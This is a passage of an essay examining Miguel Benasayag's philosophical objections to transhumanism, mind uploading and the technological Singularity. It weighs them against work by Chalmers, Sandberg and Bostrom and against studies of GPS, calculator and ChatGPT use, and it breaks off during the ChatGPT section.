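# Miguel Benasayag's critique of transhumanism and the technological Singularity

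## Who is Miguel Benasayag, and what is he arguing against?

Miguel Benasayag (born 1953) is an Argentine-born philosopher and psychoanalyst who lives in France. Since the early 2010s he has written against transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take human beings beyond their biological limits, including ageing and death. He also writes against the idea of a technological Singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and changes civilisation irreversibly. He thinks both ideas rest on a mistake about what life and intelligence are, a more basic objection than that of the many critics who think them dangerous or a long way off. He uses the term "singularity of the living" for whatever makes living beings different in kind from machines.

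### Life and books

Benasayag comes from Buenos Aires and in his youth was a militant of the PRT-ERP, a Marxist party with its own guerrilla army. According to Brecha's *La IA está colonizando la vida y el cerebro* (2026), he was arrested in 1974 and spent four years in prison before going into exile in France in 1978. Liaudat (2024), in *We are witnessing a massive delegation of brain functions to machines*, adds that his captors tortured him, and that he holds a medical degree from Buenos Aires and a doctorate in psychology from Paris VII. By his own account, he worked at the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris with Francisco Varela, the Chilean biologist known for the idea of autopoiesis (that a living system continually produces itself). He also says he spent more than fifteen years working on the cochlear implant, a device that gives profoundly deaf people a sensation of sound. He belongs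 to the collective Malgré tout ("in spite of everything"), which he co-founded. Nearly everything he writes mixes politics and biology, so readers often have to work out which claims rest on experiment and which on conviction.

The critique takes shape in *Fabriquer le vivant ?* (2012), a book of dialogue with the biologist Pierre-Henri Gouyon about molecular biology and genetic engineering. Thoreau (2012), in *Pierre-Henri Gouyon, Miguel Bensayag, Fabriquer le vivant ?*, describes the two men as looking for a way between two reductive views: the faith that whoever masters genetic information can rebuild living things to order, and the belief that people are born formless and society makes them. They think both views lead to the magical idea that everything is possible. They respond with the concept of emergence, the appearance in a system of a new way of working that its parts and their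 interactions do not fully explain. Benasayag later remembered the book as more of a quarrel. In a 2017 interview, he attributed to Gouyon the view that DNA is only a code and could therefore run on some other material, although Thoreau's review presents the two as allies against that kind of thinking.

In *El cerebro aumentado, el hombre disminuido* (2015), published in French as *Cerveau augmenté, homme diminué* in 2016, Benasayag turned from the gene to the brain. He worries about the delegation of functions, which means handing a machine a task the brain used to do, such as finding the way. He also argues that whatever technology makes possible tends to become a social obligation, a point Goulet (2018) quotes with approval in *L'intelligence artificielle*. For example, once mobile phones make people reachable at all hours, they are soon expected to be available.

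*La singularité du vivant* (2017) directly criticizes the idea of the Singularity, and its title applies the word to living things instead. Mazzeo (2021), in *Miguel Benasayag, La singolarità del vivente*, calls the book a provisional synthesis of more than twenty years' work. In *La tyrannie des algorithmes* (2019), Benasayag and his interviewer, Meyran, turn to politics and discuss the risk that algorithms fed on mass data will steer democracies. *La inteligencia artificial no piensa (el cerebro tampoco)* (2023), written with Ariel Pennisi, extends the argument to systems like ChatGPT. Its title means "Artificial intelligence does not think (neither does the brain)", and the claim about the brain is the bolder one. Benasayag holds that a whole living body thinks, and that the brain is one of its organs.

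### Transhumanism and the Singularity

The philosopher Max More gave an early definition of transhumanism in 1990. Diéguez reports in *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafio posthumano* that More described it as a set of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition. These philosophies share humanism's respect for reason and science and its preference for this life over any supernatural one. They differ from humanism in expecting radical changes to human nature from things like neuroscience, life extension and artificial "ultraintelligence".

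Two of the movement's projects matter most to Benasayag. The first is human enhancement, which means raising a healthy person's capacities by technical means. Benasayag calls this "augmentation" and distinguishes it from repairing a lost function. When enthusiasts tell him that medicine has always augmented people, with spectacles and pacemakers for instance, he answers that these are repairs. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did not make this distinction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He counted every improvement in access to information as in some sense an increase over natural intelligence, which would mean that enhancement began long ago, almost unnoticed. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

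The other project is mind uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer so that the person continues there. Its best-known advocate, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, supports it partly because, as Diéguez explains, he wants people to merge with superintelligent machines (machines that far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task) so that the machines do not displace them. Kurzweil concludes that the machines of the future will be human even though they are not biological. Diéguez doubts that inference, and so does Benasayag, for different reasons.

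The idea of the Singularity goes back to a short argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965 and that Vinge quotes. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

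Vinge named the event and took a darker view of it. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that become "awake", computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and hardware was improving steadily, so he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He considered human extinction a possible outcome. He also accepted that the Singularity might never come, for instance if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right to argue against machine minds.

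Kurzweil is far more optimistic, and he quantifies his argument. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea, and he followed it in 2024 with *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Both books rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that technology improves exponentially and that when one kind of technology reaches its limits, another takes over. In *Reinventing humanity* he says the rate of innovation doubles every decade, and he expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. That figure can be reconstructed by counting each decade at the rate reached by its end, which gives 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460 years.

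The case for particular dates is narrower. As Kurzweil put it in Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), it runs roughly as follows:

1. The number of calculations per second that a dollar buys has grown exponentially since 1939, through relays, transistors and integrated circuits.
2. Matching what a human being can do takes about a trillion calculations per second.
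3. The trend gets there by 2029, when a computer will be able to do anything a human can.
4. The growth continues, and by 2045 people will link their brains wirelessly to computers in the cloud and think with both. This is the Singularity in Kurzweil's sense.

By his figures, a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and buys 135 billion on the latest machines. That is about a 19-quadrillion-fold increase (he said 75 quadrillion on air, which his figures do not support), or about 54 doublings, roughly one every year and a half. He expects medicine to accelerate too. He estimates that it now adds about four months to people's life expectancy for every year they live, and expects it to add a full year sometime between 2029 and 2035.

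Diéguez objects that no physical mechanism forces the curve to continue, and that every known exponential growth flattens eventually. Kurzweil accepts this for Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, but not for his own generalisation of it. I think the second step deserves more suspicion than the first, because it assumes that a machine becomes as capable as a human by reaching a certain number of calculations.

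Benasayag also disagrees with Kurzweil on this point. He accepts that a computer calculates billions of times faster than a brain, but replies that calculating is only part of what a brain does.

In France his usual opponent is Laurent Alexandre, a doctor and entrepreneur who wrote *La Mort de la mort* ("The Death of Death", 2011), on how medical technology will transform humanity. In Ravet (2017), *Nous ne sommes pas des machines*, Benasayag complained that Alexandre is a complete transhumanist who will not admit it. He says Alexandre concedes that some aspects are worrying, then adds that there is no alternative and people will have to live with it. Alexandre might dispute this description, which comes from an opponent. In the United States, Benasayag's target is the Singularity University, which Pratiques (2017) describes as a private company, co-founded by Kurzweil in 2008, that combines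 a university, a think tank and a business incubator.

### An old promise and a new fear

Benasayag told Pratiques that these ideas attract people because digital technology is reviving a religious promise in a world in crisis. The promise, as much Platonic as Christian, is that true life lies beyond the body, which is a prison. In the digital version, the prisoner is the algorithm rather than the soul.

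Benasayag also told Ravet that transhumanism has a more modern ancestry in the promise, made by Descartes and his heirs, of freedom through the technical mastery of nature. He argues that climate change and the loss of species ought to have discredited that promise, but new technology has revived it. The same person who sees polluted water, earth and air, he says, looks at a smartphone and sees a radiant future. He calls this a symptom of a social illness in which fear produces an enormous wish to escape, and calls transhumanism an "obscurantist religion" impervious to facts. He gives a more local explanation for Argentina and Brazil, where democracy disappointed the people who had fought the dictatorships for it, political projects dried up, and new technology met almost no resistance because it seemed to make a hard life easier.

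Parts of this are plausible. Diéguez also remarks that the great religions have always promised victory over death. But the diagnosis fits some transhumanists much better than others. In his definition, More expressly prefers this life to a supernatural one. Kurzweil is involved with a company that makes artificial kidneys, which seems inconsistent with wanting to be rid of the body. The charge of despising the body fits uploading, but it fits the extension of healthy life rather badly. Some believers in the Singularity are also open to evidence. Vinge described what the world would look like if he were wrong, with hardware progress levelling off and no machine ever waking up, and Kurzweil has named a year for the Singularity. In interviews, Benasayag offers cultural observations, not a survey of what transhumanists believe or fear.

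A more serious difficulty is that explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. A patient may trust a cancer treatment only out of terror, and the treatment may still work. A hostile reader could likewise trace Benasayag's distrust of Silicon Valley to his years in a revolutionary party, but that would not settle whether anyone can copy a brain.

Benasayag seems to see this. He told Pratiques that the work combines an anthropological study of the promise with a scientific inquiry into whether something in living things resists modelling. His critique has to rest mainly on the scientific inquiry, which depends above all on his contrast between an organism, in which the whole comes before the parts, and an aggregate, a sum of parts to which more can always be added.

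He denies that any of this makes him a technophobe, and he rejected the label again in Traces' *The machine of the world* (2024). Asked there whether the machines should be stopped, he answered "Impossible", saying that people are already hybridised with them, whether they realise it or not. In Madrussan's conversation with him, *Colonizzati e pensanti*, he observed that the digital world, unlike a number of living species, is not going to disappear. He and Alexandre both say that people will have to live with the technology, but they disagree about the terms. Benasayag wants hybridisation, in which life and technology join and each keeps its own nature, but he thinks what is happening is colonisation, in which life is reshaped to fit the machine.

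His examples of how to get there are modest. He told Liaudat about artists who once worked in papier-mâché and now use computers, but are too absorbed in their work for the computer to divert them from it. He also mentioned a small Guaraní village in Paraguay whose people had decided not to connect to the internet before ten at night.

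## Why does he say that a mind cannot be copied into a machine?

Benasayag told Pratiques in 2017 that some researchers believe they can collect all the information in a brain and load it onto a hard disk, along with algorithms that can learn. He gives the example of a man called Robert. As they imagine it, the Robert in the machine would keep learning about the world and his own family, unlike a library where people could only look up what Robert thinks. This raises the question of whether Robert is in the biological brain, which is decaying, or in the machine, where engineers can keep improving him.

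When Benasayag tells colleagues that nobody can model a brain completely, they ask him why not, and whether God is stopping him. They consider the project reasonable, though nobody knows how to do it yet. He therefore needs to identify an obstacle in how living things are built that better computers would not remove.

The question about Robert combines several others: whether the copy would behave like him, whether it would feel anything, and whether, even if fully conscious, it would be Robert. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) illustrates the last of these in *Mind Uploading*, an excerpt from a 2010 paper. He imagines a man called Dave whose brain is scanned without damage, leaving BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would say that BioDave keeps the house and the friends, because he is Dave and the other is a copy. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave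 is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave.

That argument leads to Benasayag's conclusion about Robert without any theory of life. Chalmers does not think it settles the matter, since one could also hold that Dave survives as both. He leans towards optimism, but would hesitate before a procedure that destroyed his brain. He cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers on the related case of a teleporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter. In that survey, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

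Benasayag's own claim is stronger. He says the machine could not contain anything like Robert in the first place. The most detailed opposing plan is *Whole Brain Emulation*, by the Oxford researchers Sandberg and Bostrom (2008). It proposes scanning a particular brain in fine detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. It also lists the assumptions that must be true for this to work. Benasayag was not replying to the paper, but he denies several of these assumptions.

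### The whole and its parts

Benasayag's central argument is that an organism is not an aggregate, a distinction he takes from Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment*. As he summarised it for Traces, an organism functions "for" and "through" all of its parts, and no part is conceivable on its own. A heart works as a muscle, but it also works as the pump of a particular animal. A machine is only an aggregate, which is why he told Madrussan that it is naive to ask which human quality it still lacks. Engineers can always add a module, but even one for self-awareness would be just another app, and the machine would still lack "the whole".

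He illustrates this with a lift, which he says is not a unit because it needs a motor, and the lift and motor together need a building. By that reasoning an animal would not be a unit either, because it needs air, food and gut bacteria, and Benasayag himself insists that nobody can isolate a body from the world around it. He offers a better criterion in *El colonialismo algorítmico y la singularidad de lo vivo* (2025), where he says that a living thing makes itself a whole by having limits. A machine can always take another module, but past a certain point adding modules to a living being diminishes it.

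Sandberg and Bostrom assume the opposite, which they call "non-organicism". They say that emulating a brain requires knowing its component parts and how they interact, but not a total understanding of the brain. Suppose the brain combines an object's colour and shape into one perception through rhythms in which many neurons fire together. If these rhythms arise from the neurons and their connections, a correct model of those neurons and connections will also produce them, and nobody would have to program the rhythms.

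Whether this answers Benasayag depends on what he means by saying that the whole comes before the parts. He may mean that parts get their shape and function from the organism in which they grow. That is true of neurons, but a scan of an adult brain would record neurons that already had that shape. Or he may mean that the whole makes the parts do things that their own physics and their neighbours' influence do not explain. This would defeat emulation. Physiologists could also detect it, because a neuron would sometimes respond in ways that its chemistry and inputs did not predict, but Benasayag cites no such finding.

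Chalmers's argument from gradual replacement makes the difficulty sharper. Surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that respond to every input exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months no neurons are left. Dave's behaviour never changes, and he keeps saying that he feels the same. There are three things that could have happened to his consciousness:

1. It vanished at one of the steps. But one can divide that step into smaller ones, until a single neuron makes the difference between a rich mental life and none.
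2. It faded. Then at some stage Dave saw in black and white, say, while sincerely reporting colours.
3. It stayed.

Chalmers finds the first two very hard to believe and accepts the third. He argues similarly that if replacing 1% of Dave does not make him someone else, a hundred such replacements don't either.

Benasayag could answer with his view, as Mazzeo explains it, that an organism must constantly lose and renew its parts to stay itself. A newborn, for example, soon loses nearly all the cells and molecules it was born with. A stone or a smartphone, by contrast, has to keep its parts. On this view, the surgeons are turning Dave from an organism into that other kind of thing, even if nobody notices. But renewal also helps Chalmers's case. Benasayag told Pratiques that a person does not stay the same over twenty years by keeping the same atoms. If a person can survive a complete change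 of atoms, someone has to explain why the new ones cannot be silicon. The newborn example also fits the brain poorly. Sandberg and Bostrom note that the adult neocortex, the brain's outer layer, produces few new neurons, so it mostly keeps the cells it has, although their molecules change.

He could also accept Chalmers's conclusion. He told Madrussan that the great difference between people and machines is the body, and that consciousness is not at the centre of anything. He might then say that the replaced Dave is conscious but no longer alive, though most people who want uploading would probably accept that outcome.

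### Hardware, software and sculpture

Benasayag's second argument is against comparing the brain to hardware and thought to the software running on it. He told Ravet that the comparison fails because thinking, feeling and acting continually change the brain's anatomy, while a computer's components stay as they are. In the 2025 article he calls the comparison a new metaphysical dualism. He blames it on an exaggerated reading of Claude Shannon's theory of information and on *L'homme neuronal* ("Neuronal Man"), in which, he says, the neurobiologist Jean-Pierre Changeux treated the brain as a computer-like machine with discrete states. He says that not even a synapse, the junction between two neurons, transmits information. Instead, one cell disturbs the other, which responds according to its own organisation.

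He is right that the brain's anatomy keeps changing. Sandberg and Bostrom report that the branches of neurons grow and retract over months, and that some of the small spines that carry synapses change within hours or days, although most last for many months. They treat these changes as another process to model. In an emulation, the brain's anatomy would be data, which the program could alter as experience alters the original. The computer's chips would stay fixed, but nobody proposes to model Robert's neurons as chips. Sandberg and Bostrom say that modelling the changes would be technically involved, but they expect it to need little computing power compared with modelling the neurons' activity.

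In *Lo vivo es aquello que no está totalmente sobredeterminado* (Parera, Chelotti and Lera, 2025), Benasayag makes a bolder version of the claim, saying that a living brain retains no information anywhere. He describes the brain as a sculpture. Water running over a stone leaves a groove that later water follows, and people call that groove "memory".

This is a strange conclusion to draw from the image. A groove does carry information in Shannon's sense, because someone who examines the stone can work out where the water ran. If experience is stored as shape, an emulator should scan the shape. The image of the brain as a sculpture therefore fits Sandberg and Bostrom's position at least as well as Benasayag's. He can still fairly say that a brain does not keep its past in files that someone could move elsewhere without copying the structure too.

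### The thinking body

Benasayag's claim that the body thinks, not the brain, is also an argument against copying Robert. In *El cerebro no piensa, piensa el cuerpo*, Benasayag and Pennisi (2024) call the brain an indispensable "vector" of symbolic thought. They borrow the idea from mechanics, where several forces combine to produce a resultant that is not identical with any of them. The other vectors include the rest of the body, language, culture and history. In the 2025 article, Benasayag says that thought does not come out of the brain as bile comes out of the gall bladder.

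If this is right, copying only Robert's brain would copy just one contributor to his thinking. Sandberg and Bostrom partly agree. They assume the brain and some parts of the body are enough, but their design connects the emulated brain either to a simulated body in simulated surroundings or to a robot body. They point out that people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days. They also consider the spinal cord, which can learn. It has about 13.5 million neurons, roughly a ten-thousandth of the brain's number, so including it would add almost nothing to the work. Without it, the emulated person might need months to learn to move again. But people with spinal injuries do not become different people, which is evidence that some parts of the body matter much less than others to who someone is.

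The body's chemistry matters too. Benasayag pointed out in Pratiques that emotion and perception depend partly on gut bacteria. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that hormones, nutrients and perhaps immune signals affect the brain, and that an emulation would have to include some of this. They estimate that human metabolism involves around 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change slowly compared with neural activity. They conclude that a model of the body's chemistry would be complicated, but relatively simple compared with the model of the brain. It would become more complex if it had to include the interactions between proteins, which number about 650,000 according to one estimate they cite.

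The cultural part of the argument supports his conclusion less well. If thought belongs to a collective process in which brains take part, an emulated Robert who spoke Spanish and quarrelled with his sister would take part too. Benasayag and Pennisi even say that whether the machine thinks does not matter to them in the end, because it already acts as a very powerful vector in the process. To exclude the emulated Robert, Benasayag needs a different argument, that a simulated body is not a body.

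### The map and the territory

Benasayag told Pratiques that those who believe everything can be modelled act as though the map could replace the territory, because they are convinced that the territory consists of nothing but the map. He gave Ravet a practical example, genetically modified crops in South America, and said that people who model living things treat whatever is peculiar to living things as "noise" and remove it to improve the model.

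Every model leaves something out, so the objection about noise matters only if the missing part is relevant. Sandberg and Bostrom make the same point in engineering terms. They use "simulation" for a model with only some of a system's properties and "emulation" for one with all the relevant properties, and they say it is crucial to know which properties are relevant. Their plan depends on what they call scale separation. Computers have it, since one can reproduce what a computer does without modelling the currents in its circuits, because small differences in current do not affect the logic. Turbulent fluid lacks this separation because its small-scale motion keeps affecting the large-scale flow.

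Nobody had shown which of these the brain resembles. Most of the experts at the 2007 workshop behind the plan guessed that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two suspected that, at least at first, it would also need some detail about protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom say that if no suitable scale exists, whole brain emulation is infeasible. This is the closest their work comes to the structural barrier that Benasayag is looking for, and it is much more precise than his talk of maps, because researchers could investigate whether such a scale exists.

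Another version of the map argument would apply even to a perfect map. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a thing is different from producing it, since a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. By the same reasoning, a simulated stomach digests no food, and a simulated Robert might think no thoughts. This is probably the best support available for Benasayag's position, because he would not have to show that the model leaves anything out.

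Chalmers replies that whether a simulation shares a property with the thing it simulates depends on the property. A simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how the parts affect one another. He thinks the same is true of consciousness, and argues for this from the gradual replacement of Dave's brain. Being alive looks more like being wet, since a simulated metabolism doesn't keep any matter in order. So Benasayag has a good case that an emulated Robert would not be alive. To conclude that Robert would not think either, Benasayag also needs the premise that only living things think, which his opponents dispute.

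### What Turing proved

Benasayag told Ravet that Alan Turing himself admitted that not everything is computable, even in arithmetic, and that this must be all the more true of brains and ecosystems, which are vastly more complex. The first half is correct. The proof, in its usual modern form, starts from the assumption that a program H can determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text. D runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, H's answer about D is therefore wrong in either case, so H cannot exist. Since one can translate questions about programs into questions about whole numbers, no program can answer every question in arithmetic either.

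The second half of the argument does not follow. Turing proved that no program can solve certain problems, but he did not prove that brains can solve them. No general method can tell, for every program, whether a laptop will ever finish running it, yet a second computer can emulate the laptop perfectly, one step at a time. Complexity doesn't help the argument either, because a very complex process can still be computable.

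Benasayag would need evidence that some uncomputable process affects what people think or do. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued for something similar, but Benasayag's remark to Ravet contains no such argument. His opponents have no proof either. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that brain activity is computable, or that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour, and Chalmers says that his replacement argument fails if a neuron's responses are uncomputable.

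An emulated Robert would also soon diverge from the original, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences growing until two runs no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom answer that real brains are noisy too, and that the emulation only needs to do something Robert might have done.

### The charge of vitalism

Vitalism is the doctrine that living things contain a special principle or force beyond physics and chemistry. Benasayag told Traces that colleagues suspect people like him of being "vitalists" who want to slip a non-scientific element into the definition of life. He replies that the living and the artificial differ qualitatively, and that this difference is very hard to establish scientifically because researchers reason only in terms of what they can measure.

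But Benasayag told Pratiques that vitalist and spiritualist answers were inadmissible. When Pope Francis invited him to the Vatican to talk about children and algorithms, he told the Pope that they had to find what makes the living different, but that the answer could not be the soul. According to Benasayag, Francis replied, "That's why we called you." Benasayag also broke with his colleague Francisco Varela's approach. He told Parera and colleagues that Varela's definition of life as self-production left out heredity and allowed for the view that living things are a kind of mechanism.

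If the singularity of the living is an extra ingredient, Benasayag is a vitalist after all. If it is a form of organisation, he has to explain why only living matter can have it. Chalmers says that nobody understands how either silicon or neurons could be conscious, and that no known difference in principle favours neurons. Benasayag's best option is probably to say that he means the organisation of an organism that makes and renews its own parts. That would exclude Robert's hard disk and every computer now in use, but not an artificial organism that maintained itself, whatever it was made of.

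He presents all this as a hypothesis and defends it with a wager. If there is a singularity of the living, he writes in the 2025 article, people are endangering it. If there isn't, he and his colleagues have been too cautious and wasted their time, but done no harm. But if he is wrong and uploading does preserve people, there is harm, because those who refused it on his advice have lost their lives.

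### How far brain emulation has come

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged that computers were already powerful enough to simulate a fruit fly's brain. But nobody had mapped the full wiring of one. In October 2024 FlyWire, an international research consortium, published a wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons.

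A simulation as large as a human brain is not necessarily a copy of one. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. It took 50 days on 27 processors to produce one second of activity. To save memory, the program generated the connections between neurons whenever it needed them, so it did not reproduce the connections in any particular person's brain.

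Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 plan for emulating a brain has several stages. Researchers would first need a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts. A working emulation would then have to show ordinary brain activity, such as sleep or waking, followed by the behaviour and learning typical of the species, and then the habits of one individual. Someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. A wiring diagram belongs near the start of this process. It leaves out much of the chemistry that changes how neurons respond, and by 2008 researchers already knew of more than 200 substances with such effects. A group at Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, is updating the plan to take account of later advances.

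CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme*, an opinion piece, says the main obstacle is biological rather than computational, because biologists cannot yet explain how a brain becomes the brain of a particular self. Sandberg and Bostrom would answer that a thing can be copied without being explained. In any case, more research could remove this obstacle. Benasayag's objection is meant to hold however much research is done, but only some of his arguments could support an objection that strong.

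If someone emulated a particular fly, and the emulation learned, rewired itself and kept the fly's habits, it would be very hard to maintain, at least for flies, that changing anatomy rules out a software model, that uncomputable processes govern behaviour, or that the whole adds something beyond the parts and their interactions. If someone read a learned habit off a preserved brain, the claim that brains retain no information would be false in any ordinary sense of "information". Researchers could also test the claim about the body by giving the same emulated brain a crude body and then a detailed one. Failure would be harder to interpret because a poor scan might be the cause, unless it turned out that the brain's details matter at every scale, however small.

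No such experiment would show whether the emulated fly felt anything, or whether an emulated Robert was Robert. Sandberg and Bostrom put consciousness and personal identity at the far end of their series and do not examine them. Chalmers expects doubts to fade once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who seem the same as ever. He may be right, but Robert's family would be judging by his behaviour, and a perfect copy who was not Robert would behave the same way.

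## Does he show that augmenting the brain diminishes the person?

Nobody can upload a person's mind yet, but many people already let machines do work that their brains used to do. Benasayag holds that their brains become simpler as a result, and that the people are diminished, whatever the machines add. The claim about brains is easier to check than anything he says about uploading, because researchers can scan and test living people. Even if that claim is true, it would not automatically follow that the people are diminished.

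### Repair and augmentation

Benasayag has no quarrel with repair, whether by spectacles or by the cochlear implants he worked on. His objection is to augmenting healthy people.

Transhumanists reply that the line between repair and augmentation is blurred, and they have good examples. A vaccine gives a healthy child resistance to disease that the child would not otherwise have, and slowing ageing could count as either repair or augmentation. A single device can also be either, depending on who uses it. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed 895 drivers aged 65 or over. Among those who were poor at finding their way, those who used GPS drove more. For them GPS works much like a pair of spectacles, but for a healthy taxi driver of thirty it is an augmentation.

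A blurred line can still have clear cases on either side, and Benasayag needs only those for his argument. But he has to show that augmentation causes harm in them.

### From delegation to atrophy

His account of the harm, which he gave most fully to Traces and Liaudat, runs as follows:

1. A person hands a task to a machine, so the part of the brain that did the task has less to do.
2. In the past, the brain recycled the freed region for some other use.
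3. Recycling is slow and can take hundreds of years.
4. Digital machines are taking over many functions very quickly, which leaves no time for recycling.
5. The idle region therefore atrophies, like the muscle of an arm that no longer lifts anything.

The third step is the weakest. Benasayag's example of recycling is the invention of writing, though his account varies between interviews. He told Traces that the recycled region had previously served memory, and he told Liaudat that it had read signs in nature. In either version, nobody is born able to read. Every child's brain has to adapt to reading within a few years, so recycling can happen well within one lifetime. The slow part was inventing scripts and spreading schools, which took centuries. Benasayag could reply that no one has yet invented the equivalent of schools for the digital world. That may be true, but a lack of institutions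 doesn't imply that an idle brain region must shrink.

He accepts some of the changes that tools make in the brain. Playing the violin alters a musician's neural connections, he told Liaudat, and he counts this as real hybridisation because musician and instrument develop together and remain different things. He calls it colonisation when people deny that difference. Colonisers regarded Indigenous and African people as incomplete Europeans who had to be brought up to standard, and he thinks colleagues who see only a quantitative difference between life and machines treat living things the same way. The comparison explains his objection, but it gives no test for distinguishing a violin's effect on the brain from a GPS's, which the supposed atrophy would provide.

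### Drivers with GPS and children with calculators

Benasayag told Pratiques in 2017 that taxi drivers who constantly use GPS suffer atrophy of the "subcortical nuclei" that map space and time. He probably means the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that supports memory and navigation, since UP Magazine (2015) reports that he named it in a talk. He later told Liaudat that new taxi drivers in Paris worked with GPS while those in London worked without it, and that after three years the relevant nuclei were poorly developed in the Paris group. He says his team did this study and others repeated it, but he cites no publication.

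Even if the study went exactly as he describes, it would not show atrophy, because a region that never grew has not shrunk. The comparison between the two cities is also unfair, because trainee taxi drivers in London must memorise about 25,000 streets to get a licence.

Training to become a London taxi driver changes the brain. Maguire, Gadian and colleagues (2000), in *Navigation-related structural change in the hippocampi of taxi drivers*, found that the back of the hippocampus was larger in London taxi drivers than in other people, and the front smaller. The difference was greater in those who had driven taxis for longer. Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, then followed 79 trainees and 31 men who were not training. Three to four years later, they rescanned the comparison group, the 39 trainees who had qualified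 and 20 who had failed. The back of the hippocampus had grown in those who qualified. It had not changed in those who failed or in the comparison group. London drivers would therefore differ from Paris drivers even if GPS had no effect on the Parisians.

Neither study looked at GPS. The closest support for Benasayag is an earlier finding, which Woollett and Maguire mention, that retired taxi drivers show the opposite pattern to working ones. This hints that the growth reverses when people stop using what they learned. But Woollett and Maguire also found a drawback to doing without machines, as the newly qualified drivers were worse than the comparison group at recalling a complicated figure half an hour after seeing it.

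A skill can also change without any visible change in the size of the brain region that supports it. Zheng and colleagues, in *Newly trained navigation and verbal memory skills in humans elicit changes*, randomly assigned 75 young adults to navigation training, memory training or educational videos, with ten two-hour sessions each. The trained groups got better at what they practised, but their hippocampal volume did not change. A few weeks may be too short for growth, but a poor sense of direction is still not enough to infer that the hippocampus has shrunk.

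The evidence that GPS weakens the skill itself is better, though still thin. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes. In one maze, the drivers learned which paths led to hidden objects, then saw the paths in new pairs. Drivers who had learned where each path lay in relation to the landmarks could still find the objects, but those who had learned a rule such as "go left at the pyramids" tended to go wrong. People who had used GPS more over their lives did worse on five of the study's eleven measures. The correlations were weak, between about 0.20 and 0.26 in size, so GPS use accounted for roughly 4% to 7% of the variation on those measures.

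Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more on three of the eleven measures, including how well they could draw a map of a maze. Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS probably caused the decline, because if people had turned to GPS to make up for a poor sense of direction, heavy users would be expected to rate theirs lower, and they did not. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. In the maze with the rearranged paths, people who thought they had a good sense of direction did worse on the final test. Dahmani and Bohbot warn against strong conclusions from such a small group, and they did not scan anyone's brain.

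In the much larger survey by Morrissey and colleagues, people who used GPS more often had less confidence in their sense of direction but did no worse on objective tests of orientation and memory. The survey doesn't refute the Montreal result, because its drivers were older and it took place at a single point in time, but it makes a large general effect less likely.

Benasayag's other example is a child learning to work out a square root or a logarithm. He says brain scans show the child's brain becoming more complex in structure, with neurons migrating and networks forming, and that none of this happens if the child presses a button on a calculator. He cites no study for this either. Standard scans cannot show neurons migrating, and Woollett and Maguire say they could not tell from their own scans which kind of cell change had enlarged the hippocampus. It is very plausible that a child who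 never practises a method doesn't learn it, but calculators do not seem to have made children worse at mathematics. In a 2003 review of 54 studies, Aimee Ellington found that calculators did not hinder the development of mathematical skills, and that skills improved when calculators were part of both teaching and tests.

This research does not support Benasayag's claim as he words it. It shows that demanding practice can enlarge part of the brain and suggests that people who rely on GPS may become somewhat worse at finding their way without it. No study here shows that using a GPS or a calculator shrinks any part of the brain.

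### Writing and learning with AI

Benasayag told Liaudat that few people were alarmed by such effects until ChatGPT arrived. Since then the research has grown quickly, and some of it is stronger than any of the research on GPS.

The best-known study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Kosmyna and colleagues. Fifty-four people wrote essays over three sessions, a third with a language model, a third with a search engine and a third with no help, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The language-model group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session in which the language-model and unaided groups swapped conditions, and those who now wrote unaided did not fully recover.

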